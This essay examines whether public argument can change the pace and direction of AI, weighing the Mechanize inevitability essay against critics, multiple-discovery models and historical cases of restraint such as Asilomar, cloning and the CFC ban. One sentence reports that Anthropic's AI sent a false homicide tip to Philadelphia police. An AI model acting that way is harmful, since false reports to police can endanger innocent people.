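# Can Ideas and Public Debate Change the Course of AI, and Does One Person's Contribution Count?

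## What it means for an idea to change the course of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Since the early 2020s, a handful of companies have been building increasingly capable general systems, and people disagree about what determines the course of that work. Some think the physics of computing, the price of chips, and rivalry among firms and states determine it, and that books, open letters and votes make little difference. Others think that engineers, investors, officials and voters act on what they believe, so an argument that changes enough beliefs can change what companies build.

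The disagreement matters because someone who thinks the outcome is already settled has little reason to work on it. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe people in AI safety who have given up hope of a policy solution after reports that AI was already speeding up AI development. The three journalists call this despair premature.

### Five things that could change

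"The course of AI" covers at least five things. The first is whether anyone ever builds a given capability, such as an AI system that can train a more powerful successor without human help. The second is when they build it, and the third is who builds it, such as an American company, a Chinese one or a government laboratory. The fourth is its form, since a system that pursues goals on its own for weeks differs a good deal from a tool that answers when somebody asks. The fifth is the safeguards, such as tests before release, outside inspectors or a way to shut the system off. Timing is a matter of *pace*, and the other four are matters of *direction*.

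A claim can be true of one of these questions and false of another. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. On his view, the claim that AI is coming whatever we do is roughly right about whether AI will be developed, but badly wrong about when, by whom, in what form and with what safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he writes as if nearly everything else were open. On timing, he has postponed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and wants laws that limit the speed of development. On who develops AI, he wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China, so that authoritarian states do not get there first. On form, he thinks the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it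 and how well they can look inside it. On safeguards, he asks for compulsory testing and for independent evaluators with the same access as an employee.

Amodei gives three reasons for the closed part: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. These are mostly reasons against *wanting* to stop. Only the rivalry with other states bears on whether stopping is feasible, and then only on whether everyone could stop together, since Amodei says in the same passage that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also runs a company that would lose its business if the world did stop, which is a reason to ask for more argument than he gives, though it doesn't refute him.

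The mathematician Olle Häggström wants the AI industry to stop, which Amodei rules out. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, for whom slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is no remedy. He thinks Amodei's offer not to use a new frontier model for AI research during its first 14 days is more like slowing to 85. The two men could agree on every fact about the delay and still disagree about whether anything important had changed, because Amodei is counting weeks and safeguards while Häggström is asking whether the industry stops.

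### Determinism and the inevitability claim

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, separates two forms. In the strong form, a technology's internal logic dictates what happens to society. In the weak form, society pushes back on technology, but technical momentum counts for more. Jedlička objects that neither form holds across much of human history, though he grants determinism two merits: it can help chart the probable paths of AI progress, and it keeps hard constraints in view. Public argument cannot remove a data centre's need for energy, for example.

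The *inevitability claim* is narrower. It is the claim that one particular technology will arrive in roughly the same form whatever people now choose. The start-up Mechanize has defended a claim of this sort about AI in an essay. A person can hold it without being a determinist in general. The most common argument for it appeals to competition. If any firm or state that holds back loses ground to one that does not, each of them may keep choosing to build, even though all of them could, in principle, choose otherwise.

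The strength of the claim depends on what "roughly the same form" means. If it covers any powerful AI at any time this century, the claim is easy to believe but rules out very little that people care about. If it means the same kind of system, from the same companies, in the same few years and with the same precautions, the claim is bold, and evidence for the looser version doesn't support it. Scale also matters, because competition might fix the broad outline over decades and across the world while leaving a single company or legislature with plenty of choice in a given year.

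Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People therefore make choices at two points, when someone creates the invention and when others adopt it. The metaphor makes refusing sound easier than it is, since a rival may still go through the door. The essay *No True Scotland* goes further and collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, as a sign that more paths were viable than people usually suppose. A fair objection is that premodern cases may not carry over to modern industry, and the essay addresses it.

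Critics of technology fall into determinism as much as enthusiasts do. The researcher danah boyd reduces determinism to the formula "if x, then y", which fits the claim "social media will destroy democracy" as well as it fits a sales pitch. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd (2024) rejects determinism but still thinks some futures are more likely than others. An intervention, whether a new machine or law, makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, much as chemotherapy changes a patient's prospects without determining the outcome.

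### Public discourse and counterfactual effect

*Public discourse* here means published argument and discussion in a broad sense, including books, essays, letters, news, protest and conversation. Because discourse doesn't itself train models or pass laws, it can matter only if it reaches people who do, or people they depend on. In Jedlička's account, rival interpretations of AI can, under certain conditions, produce coalitions, policy demands and collective action. Those conditions are hard to meet, and much public discourse never meets them.

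To say that an idea, an act or a person changed something is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The difference between the two is the *counterfactual effect*. A natural way to put numbers on this effect is to use boyd's idea of shifting probabilities. Suppose a law has a 20% chance of passing, and an open letter raises the chance to 25%. The letter's effect is five percentage points, whether or not the law passes. If the law passes, there is a one in five chance that it needed the letter (assuming the letter could only help), though the law's supporters may well give the letter all the credit. The chance is one in five because 20 of the 25 points were there already.

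The same comparison can give different answers for different kinds of change. If a company is ten weeks ahead of its nearest rival and postpones its next model by six weeks, and the rival doesn't change its plans, the world gets the new capability six weeks later, from the same company. If the lead is only four weeks, the rival gets there first, the world waits only four weeks longer, and the postponement has changed who builds the capability first as well as when. In general, the world's delay is the smaller of the postponement and the lead, as long as the rival's plans don't change. The delay is longer if the rival slows down in response, and shorter if it speeds up to take advantage. In practice, leads are short. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely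 more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

### Who decides in December 2026

A *frontier AI company* trains the most capable general AI models, and there are few such companies. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, along with the chip maker Nvidia, as firms working out how to regulate themselves while the federal government stays largely hands-off. The heads of frontier AI companies decide what to train, when to start and what to release.

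Much of the pace of AI development depends on *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model (a program that produces text based on patterns in the text it has learned from). In this stage, the model learns from a very large body of text. Pretraining is also the longest stage and the one in which a model acquires its basic abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Because a pretraining run takes so much money and so many chips, somebody has to decide deliberately when to start it, and outsiders can argue about the date. The pace also depends on other work. Smaller research continued inside Anthropic during its postponement, which by Amodei's own account makes up for part of the lost time.

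Other people can make these decisions easier or harder. Investors supply the money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Employees have scarce skills, and they can leave or decline to join. Chip suppliers control the hardware, though that control is becoming somewhat less concentrated. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) still counts Nvidia as a major supplier, but in November Google reported nearly 100 customers for its own AI chips, and Microsoft has put its own chip into production.

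In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. But after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, Trump's Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", VandeHei and Allen report. Democrats take over Congress in the new year, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes proposals ranging from compulsory incident reports to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether federal rules should override the laws that several states have been passing.

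An idea can have an effect without persuading everyone. It may be enough to persuade a few executives or a committee chair, or to persuade so many people that executives and committee chairs cannot ignore them.

### Three claims

Most arguments about whether ideas can change the course of AI rest on one of three claims: that people's beliefs about what is inevitable affect what happens, that collective discussion puts pressure on decision-makers, or that one person's influence is negligible.

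Belief that AI is inevitable could make people build it faster and regulate it less. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points to the competitive pressure that comes with believing AI will transform society, since the prize for being first then looks enormous. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that accounts of AI as predetermined narrow the range of policies that anyone considers, and *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) adds that critics who accept the premise confine themselves to moderating or delaying the harm.

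*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes recurring themes in US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often presented AI as unavoidable; William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper concludes that a belief in inevitability led him to think legislation would neither slow AI nor meaningfully shape it. That seems to go further than his quoted words, which concern a pause. A senator can think a pause hopeless and still want strict safeguards, and Blumenthal may have doubted the pause simply because he expected too few votes for it. The hearings show that the belief was circulating among people with power, but not what those people would have done without it.

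Some of the people applying collective pressure believe it works. A group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and the states had begun to act. She follows the issue closely and has a stake in it, so her judgement is informative about the mood in Washington but rather weak evidence of what caused it.

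One person's influence can be negligible even if collective pressure works, though people often treat these claims as incompatible. If a million people wrote to Congress, their letters together might raise the chance of a law passing by ten percentage points. Spread evenly, that large effect comes to one chance in ten million for each letter, which is too small to detect. Whether so small a contribution is worth making depends on how much the law would do and how little effort a letter takes. Influence isn't spread evenly either, since a senator or the head of a frontier company plainly has more than a millionth of it.

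Amodei describes a case where small acts add up much faster. When a job candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account deserves some caution because he is describing his own company's good influence and offers no figures. But the mechanism is plausible, because a few remarks can strongly influence a company when they come from people it wants to hire.

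### An order of judgement

Suppose someone says that a book led a state to require independent audits of AI companies. The first question is whether the outcome could have gone differently. If a federal law was about to impose the same audits everywhere, the book could have changed little except perhaps the date, and there is little reason to ask the remaining questions.

If the outcome was open, the next question is whether the book reached the person who made the decision, either directly or through staff, journalists, donors or voters. Timing alone doesn't show this, because a law passed six months after a book is published may have nothing to do with it.

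Even when an idea reaches decision-makers, they might have made the same decision without it. Legislators who read a book arguing for a law may already have drafted one. A serious accident might have moved them to act even if they hadn't read the book, or another author might have made the same case a few months later.

Asking what share belongs to one person makes sense only after that. The author had an editor and reviewers, the bill had a sponsor, and the sponsor had constituents who telephoned. Their counterfactual effects need not add up to 100%. If the law needed both the book and the sponsor's persistence, losing either would have stopped it, so each made the whole difference.

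## Testing the claim that the course of AI is already fixed

The founders of the start-up Mechanize want to automate the whole economy, and they think nobody can prevent it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. Their case has four premises.

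1. Technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do, and several people often invent the same thing independently.
2. Societies that have never met arrive at the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. People manage to hold back a technology only when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. When a technology brings quick, overwhelming advantages, they fail.
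4. In the long run, AI that replaces workers entirely will be far more competitive than AI that assists them.

They therefore conclude that somebody will build AI that can do virtually every job, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. They illustrate the last premise with cleaning. A person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

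The three authors have an interest in this conclusion, since their company stands to profit from full automation and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that Mechanize needs scarce engineers to believe that its path is predestined. He adds that people who really thought an outcome inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. This second point is wrong, because someone can expect a railway to get built anyway and still want it five years sooner, or want to own shares in it. The authors' interest is a good reason to check the essay for missing examples, but it doesn't make any premise false. Drago has an interest too, since he co-founded a company that builds the kind of alternative he recommends.

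### Discoveries that several people make

*Multiple discovery* means that two or more people make the same discovery or invention independently. Barnett and colleagues give several examples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium, and even dissolved the ore in the same molten mineral. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

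Scholars have long known that different people often make the same discovery independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, in a paper on whether inventions are inevitable. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that a discovery made only once needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a commentary on his work, cites the chemist Henry Cavendish. Many of his findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. If they could do so without Cavendish, his individual genius can't explain the discoveries. Merton (1963) remarks that historians, engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out such cases, which suggests that the idea of multiple discovery was itself discovered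 more than once.

The words "in principle" let Merton's proposal cover discoveries that only one person made. A chemist who reads that a rival has solved a problem will usually drop it, so many discoveries with one discoverer would have had a second if the first had not published. That is reasonable, but it means that no number of one-off discoveries could count against the proposal. It is more useful to ask how likely it was that someone else would have made the same discovery.

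The historian Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton modeled this with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a given number of rare, independent events. Suppose that 100 people besides the actual discoverer are working near a problem, and that each has a 1% chance of solving it. On average, one of them will solve it, but the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, if μ other people are expected to make a discovery, the chance that none of them does is e^-μ, where e is about 2.718. That chance is 37% when μ is 1 and 5% when μ is 3.

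The same formula applies to a set of possible discoveries. The outcomes below are for 1,000 discoveries within reach, each with the same expected number of discoverers.

| People who make the discovery | Average of 1 | Average of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 368 | 50 |
| One | 368 | 149 |
| Two | 184 | 224 |
| Three | 61 | 224 |
| Four or more | 19 | 353 |

A catalogue of multiples lists only discoveries made by two or more people, so it leaves out those that everyone missed. It still gives a clue to how many were missed, because the number of discoveries made three times divided by the number made twice is μ/3, where μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery. If a catalogue has about three times as many doubles as triples, μ is about 1. Price and Simonton both estimated μ at roughly 1 for the historical lists. If they are right, researchers missed more than a third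 of the discoveries within their reach at the time. Even hundreds of examples of simultaneous invention therefore don't show that few inventions were missed.

For AI the average is probably higher. Several rich companies are pursuing similar systems by similar methods, and their employees change jobs and talk to each other. If, on average, five others would reach a given capability, the chance that none would is under 1%. So Barnett and colleagues are probably right that no single inventor or company is indispensable to the main capabilities.

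However, the calculation assumes that people succeed or fail independently. It covers the case where one person drops out and the rest carry on, but a law or treaty can change what all of them do. Suppose there is an even chance that governments agree on a limit and nobody tries, and an even chance that they don't and an average of six people succeed. The overall average is still three, but the chance that nobody succeeds rises from 5% to about 50%. The argument has a serious gap, because multiple discovery is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable but very little evidence of whether a joint decision to hold back would work.

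### What is left open about timing and form

The model also applies to delays. If other people would make a discovery at a rate of one every two years, losing the first discoverer delays it by two years on average. The chance that somebody has made it is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 95% after six. The chance approaches certainty over time, even though it is uncertain whether anyone will make the discovery in the first few years.

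Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered a guess of this size in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. Researchers worried about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to behave as they want. Dafoe suggested that without any investment in safety, the technique might have arrived two years later, when companies found that they couldn't sell assistants that misbehaved.

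The rate also changes as computing gets cheaper. Dafoe points out that the basic method for training neural networks existed long before it had much effect, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody is likely to find what works. The price of computing therefore roughly determines the period in which breakthroughs tend to happen.

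Barnett and colleagues rely on the same idea when they discuss OpenAI's language model GPT-4. From Nvidia's revenue they infer that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. This is a single case, and they chose it from systems that were built. They don't list the systems that the chips of 2020 made possible but nobody attempted. A two-year lag also looks trivial in the history of technology, but it is long for the AI industry, at least twice Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China.

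Drago thinks deliberate choices brought modern AI forward by decades. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return backed OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people inside the company doubted it would succeed. These are good examples of people changing when modern AI arrived, but they brought it forward by decades only if nobody else would have taken similar steps as chips became cheaper. Dafoe's window makes that hard to believe, and an estimate of a few years seems easier to defend.

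The degree of convergence in *form* depends on how closely one looks. Barnett and colleagues compare technology to the eye, which vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved separately, each with a lens, an iris and a retina. The comparison is good, but it also works against their argument, because the two eyes differ in detail. The vertebrate eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, a flaw that the octopus eye lacks and that has lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

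Safeguards are often details of this kind. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt. Engineers could have had it ready for the first cars, since inventing it didn't require a combustion engine, but drivers waited decades for it. In the Poisson model, a capability and its safeguard each have their own expected number of inventors. If those numbers are 3 and 0.5, the capability has a 95% chance of being invented and the safeguard has a 39% chance. Commercial demand makes some safeguards more likely, as it did for training from human feedback. Dafoe therefore thinks people should concentrate on the safeguards that the market won't supply in time.

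### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features it shared with Spain, including irrigation, street grids, currency, a concept of zero, tax officials and a standing army. Anyone who thinks technology is purely a matter of cultural taste has to explain so many independent resemblances.

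Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which the peoples of Mesoamerica put on toys but didn't use to build carts. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that they could have pushed handcarts, and that the Maya had built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. He also mentions a geared Greek device from the second century BC that nobody matched for some fifteen centuries, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

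The wheel is a mixed case. Mesoamericans did invent it, which supports Barnett and colleagues on invention but counts against them on use. A lack of draught animals would also fit their view, since it would mean that people ignored a technology that wasn't worth using in their circumstances. Drago's point about handcarts is a fair objection to that explanation, but it doesn't show why Mesoamericans carried loads instead, or that they could easily have chosen otherwise. His examples are stronger evidence against the claim about order and speed. If a civilisation can make a complex geared machine and its successors then go without one for fifteen centuries, invention doesn't always follow quickly once the prerequisites are there.

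He is less fair when he reads the essay as saying that every society developed the wheel. It says that widely separated civilisations did, which is true. But a list of shared technologies can't show how much two societies had in common unless we also count what they didn't share. Spain, for example, had ocean-going fleets that the Aztecs lacked, which mattered a great deal when the Spanish invaded Mexico in 1519.

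### A rule that could excuse every exception

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held some technologies back. They say nuclear power could be restrained because there were other ways to generate electricity, and they discount the example of human cloning because any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear. Their examples of failed control include printing and encryption.

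Drago calls this position unfalsifiable because, whenever people abandon a technology, a defender can say that its advantages weren't decisive enough. A defender can avoid this problem by stating in advance what counts as a substitute and how quickly an advantage must arrive. The position would then be refuted if people gave up a technology that clearly met those criteria. Barnett and colleagues partly do this by specifying that the advantages must be quick as well as large, but they give no threshold for either.

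A better objection is that people can create substitutes. For a long time, nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Governments subsidised wind and solar power before they were competitive, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and in many places they now compete on cost. Barnett and colleagues treat economic incentives as one of the forces that fix the future, but here public policy changed the incentives. The change took decades, and the world burned a lot of coal in the meantime. It is unclear whether anyone could do the same for AI in a few years, and Drago admits that his own alternatives to full automation are speculative.

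### Competition as a filter

The metaphor of an invention as an open door goes back to the historian Lynn White, who wrote in 1962 that a new device doesn't compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". He made this case in academic work in 2015. It is a stronger argument for determinism than any list of inventions because it explains what drives people to adopt a technology.

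Any group can ignore a new technology. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others come under pressure to copy it, and those that refuse gradually lose resources to those that adopt it. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes several layers of selection. Individuals and cultures have a good deal of freedom locally, but a way of life needs resources to spread, and it has to survive economic rivals, hostile armies and the limits of its environment.

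Dafoe uses this to explain a long disagreement among scholars. Those who study single decisions tend to find people choosing, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. He compares the first group to scientists who watch the wind make ripples, and the second to one who notices that the sea rises and falls with the moon. The scientists watching ripples would be wrong to deny that there is a tide just because they can't see it in a ripple.

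Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunmakers not to work until, by his account, the Japanese had lost the technology. (Historians doubt that they gave up guns so completely.) In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. A revolution followed within about fifteen years, and Japan set out to learn all the Western industrial technology it could.

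The case shows that outside force can end a society's choice, though this choice lasted two centuries, partly because the sea was a barrier. AI developers have no such barrier, since a rival can catch up in months. Dafoe's argument therefore applies especially to a company or country that stops alone.

This argument applies much less to an agreement among all the main rivals, because then nobody has an advantage that puts pressure on the rest. Such an agreement may fail through cheating or mistrust, but that depends on inspection and politics as well as on the technology. Dafoe also grants that military competition has weakened in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind still moves governments. People respond to threats they expect as well as those they face, so their beliefs about a race can affect what they do before anyone has won or lost it.

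Selection is also a matter of probability. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, uses a similar mechanism in a theory of how societies develop, and writes that better technology increases the chance that a state or culture survives. Suppose that states with some technology have a 95% chance of surviving each generation and states without it have an 85% chance. After ten generations, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second remain. After one generation, the difference is only ten percentage points, and most of the states that refused the technology survive. Selection this strong would shape the course of a millennium but leave states plenty of room to choose in any particular decade. AI might change the balance of power faster than this, as Barnett and colleagues expect, but they have to show that it would.

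Competition removes only the features that set a company too far back, so other features that people might care about can survive. A company that is three months ahead can spend a week on outside tests and keep most of its lead. If a law requires its competitors to run the same tests, the company loses no ground to them by testing.

### Path dependence

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model in which the most useful technology may lose because of the order in which people happened to choose, although selection suggests that it should win. *Path dependence* means that early events affect which option prevails later, even after the reasons for those events have gone.

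In a simple version of Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of the users value A five points more than B, and the other half value B five points more. Each person who adopts a technology makes it one point more valuable to later users, because producers learn to make it better and more people can repair it. At first, everyone picks the technology they prefer. But if A gets six users ahead, even a person who prefers B does better with A, and from then on everybody chooses A. With a different order of arrivals, B could have won. If each user had improved B by two points instead of one, B would have been the better technology in the long run, but a run of early A users could still have led everyone after them to choose A.

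A favourite example is the electric car, which was on the road in the early twentieth century. Some people argue that more investment then would have put the world on a different path. Dafoe thinks such claims are "probably overstated" and that costs and benefits usually matter more than early choices. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests a moderate view, in which foresight and costly early investment might have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years. That seems about right for batteries, since enthusiasm alone could not remove their limits. But even the moderate view allows that people can change the pace, and Dafoe himself thinks sunk costs can persist, as they do in American cities built around the car.

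Drago's hopes for AI depend on a similar process. He wants companies to build tools that help people do their jobs, and he expects each generation of customers to make those tools better and cheaper. He worries that this opportunity won't last, because people who lose their jobs to automation will have less money to spend on tools that keep them useful. If he is right, the next few years matter more than the ones after. But the robot that cleans an empty room is still a problem for his view. In the long run, a system that needs a person present has to be worth the added cost of that person, and having more customers today doesn't guarantee that it will be.

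### One officer in 1983

Another reply to determinism is that a few people at a few moments decide what happens for generations. On 26 September 1983, a satellite malfunction caused the Soviet early-warning system to report five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors.

Petrov probably had a smaller effect than preventing a nuclear war, which he is often credited with, because his superiors would have had to believe a report of an attack and then decide to launch. If there was a 5% chance that they would have done so, he reduced the risk of war by five percentage points, which is still an enormous effect for one lieutenant colonel to have in a few minutes.

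Petrov's example is a good answer to part of the essay, because Barnett and colleagues write that the future course of *civilization* is fixed, to a first approximation, and a nuclear war would have altered it beyond recognition. But Petrov made a decision about the use of weapons that several countries had already built, so his example doesn't show that one person could have kept nuclear weapons from existing. It applies to AI in a similar way, since the nearest equivalent is perhaps an engineer who notices that a system is misbehaving and shuts it down.

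Some disturbances grow and others fade, so the Petrov case doesn't show that history is sensitive to every small event. Dafoe mentions that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war path of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War, despite the devastation. A person who wants to change the course of AI has to ask which kind of disturbance they are dealing with.

### From "eventually" to "now, in this form"

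Barnett and colleagues' strongest claim is that somebody will eventually build AI that can do most jobs, provided that civilisation survives and people keep making computers cheaper. Many of their critics would accept that. It is harder to justify using it to support a claim about a particular company in a particular year.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that someone builds a certain autonomous system within fifty years. The chance that someone builds it within the next three years might be 40%. If someone does, there might be a 30% chance that it is one particular company, and if it is, a 50% chance that the company skips independent testing. Multiplying the last three figures gives a 6% chance that this company builds the system within three years and skips independent testing. The figures are invented, but with any realistic ones, each added detail would make the claim less certain. A person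 who defends an untested release by saying "it's coming anyway" is using the 95% chance that someone eventually builds the system to support a claim that has only a 6% chance of being true.

The essay moves between the two claims. It begins by claiming that technologies arrive in roughly the same way whatever people choose, but later accepts that "delaying or regulating" the use of a transformative technology may be possible. That leaves the pace and at least some of the safeguards open. It still rules out giving the technology up altogether.

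Its final argument depends on this freedom. Barnett and colleagues say that people who accept that full automation is inevitable should still not try to delay it, because the wealth and medical cures it brings will probably far outweigh the harms. It is fair to argue about whether delay would be good or bad, but the argument only makes sense if delay is possible. Barnett has also written, in a passage Drago quotes, that there is roughly a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within twenty years. He thinks people could still live on redistributed wealth, which would depend on what governments decide.

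## Comparing AI with technologies that societies slowed or gave up

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many useful technologies that people deliberately held back, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and several kinds of medical research. There would be few such cases if profit and rivalry nearly always decided what people build. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also mentions penicillin, which was slow to be developed even though nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

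Penicillin shows that a valuable discovery can go unused for a decade, but nobody is neglecting AI. The other examples are closer to AI's situation because people held those technologies back for safety or ethical reasons, though Grace calls their economic value a guess.

The journalist Garrison Lovely uses history in the same way against the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI, is inevitable. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025), he responds to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "technology happens because it is possible." Lovely answers that technology comes from human choices, that powerful forces motivate those choices, and that people have shaped such forces before. An essay from the Hoover Institution objects that Lovely and others set machines against humans when people already use AI widely. But a society can use a technology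 widely and still refuse one version of it, as with cloning, where breeders clone cattle but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

### Choosing the cases

A list of successes can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or risks to other people. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it leaves out cases in which people went ahead. The collection is also small. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and many more, including human genetic engineering, that it has not.

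The historical record has the opposite bias, because the weapons that states built are much better known than the ones they didn't build. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many need much more analysis. Some probably won't qualify. For instance, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were a serious handicap.

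A fairer method is to decide which technologies count before looking at what happened to them. One could include every technology that someone could build or was close to building, that someone stood to gain from, and that many experts or citizens wanted to restrict. Six well-known cases meet these criteria, and their outcomes differed greatly. They are not a random sample, so they can suggest what helps restraint succeed but not how often it does.

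### Six attempts at restraint

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a gut bacterium, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Some experiments remained off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the precautions with decades of research without a documented public health incident. The experiments may also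 have been safer than biologists feared, which is why regulators relaxed the rules within a few years. The debate changed laboratory practice quickly because it took place mainly among the scientists who ran the laboratories.

Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and many countries later outlawed it. Restraint was less successful with germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit. Scientists publicly urged restraint in 2015, but in 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace is struck that very different countries held back without an explicit agreement, although genetic technology could have made them more competitive. Public revulsion probably helped, but demand was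 also weak. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a country that cloned people would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up.

Nuclear power offered much larger and quicker benefits. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger describes how local protesters stopped a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. The American movement never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. In Germany, a protest against a plant at Wyhl grew into a movement that produced the Green Party. The Greens entered government in 1998 and helped pass a slow phase-out of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government reversed that phase-out, then adopted its own after the 2011 Fukushima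 accident in Japan. The last German reactors closed in April 2023.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Producers cut back research on substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely, and resumed it later in the decade, when rules looked likely. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol first required a cut in CFCs of about half, and governments tightened it to a full phase-out as substitutes became available. Public argument therefore helped by making regulation likely and by giving companies a reason to look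 for alternatives.

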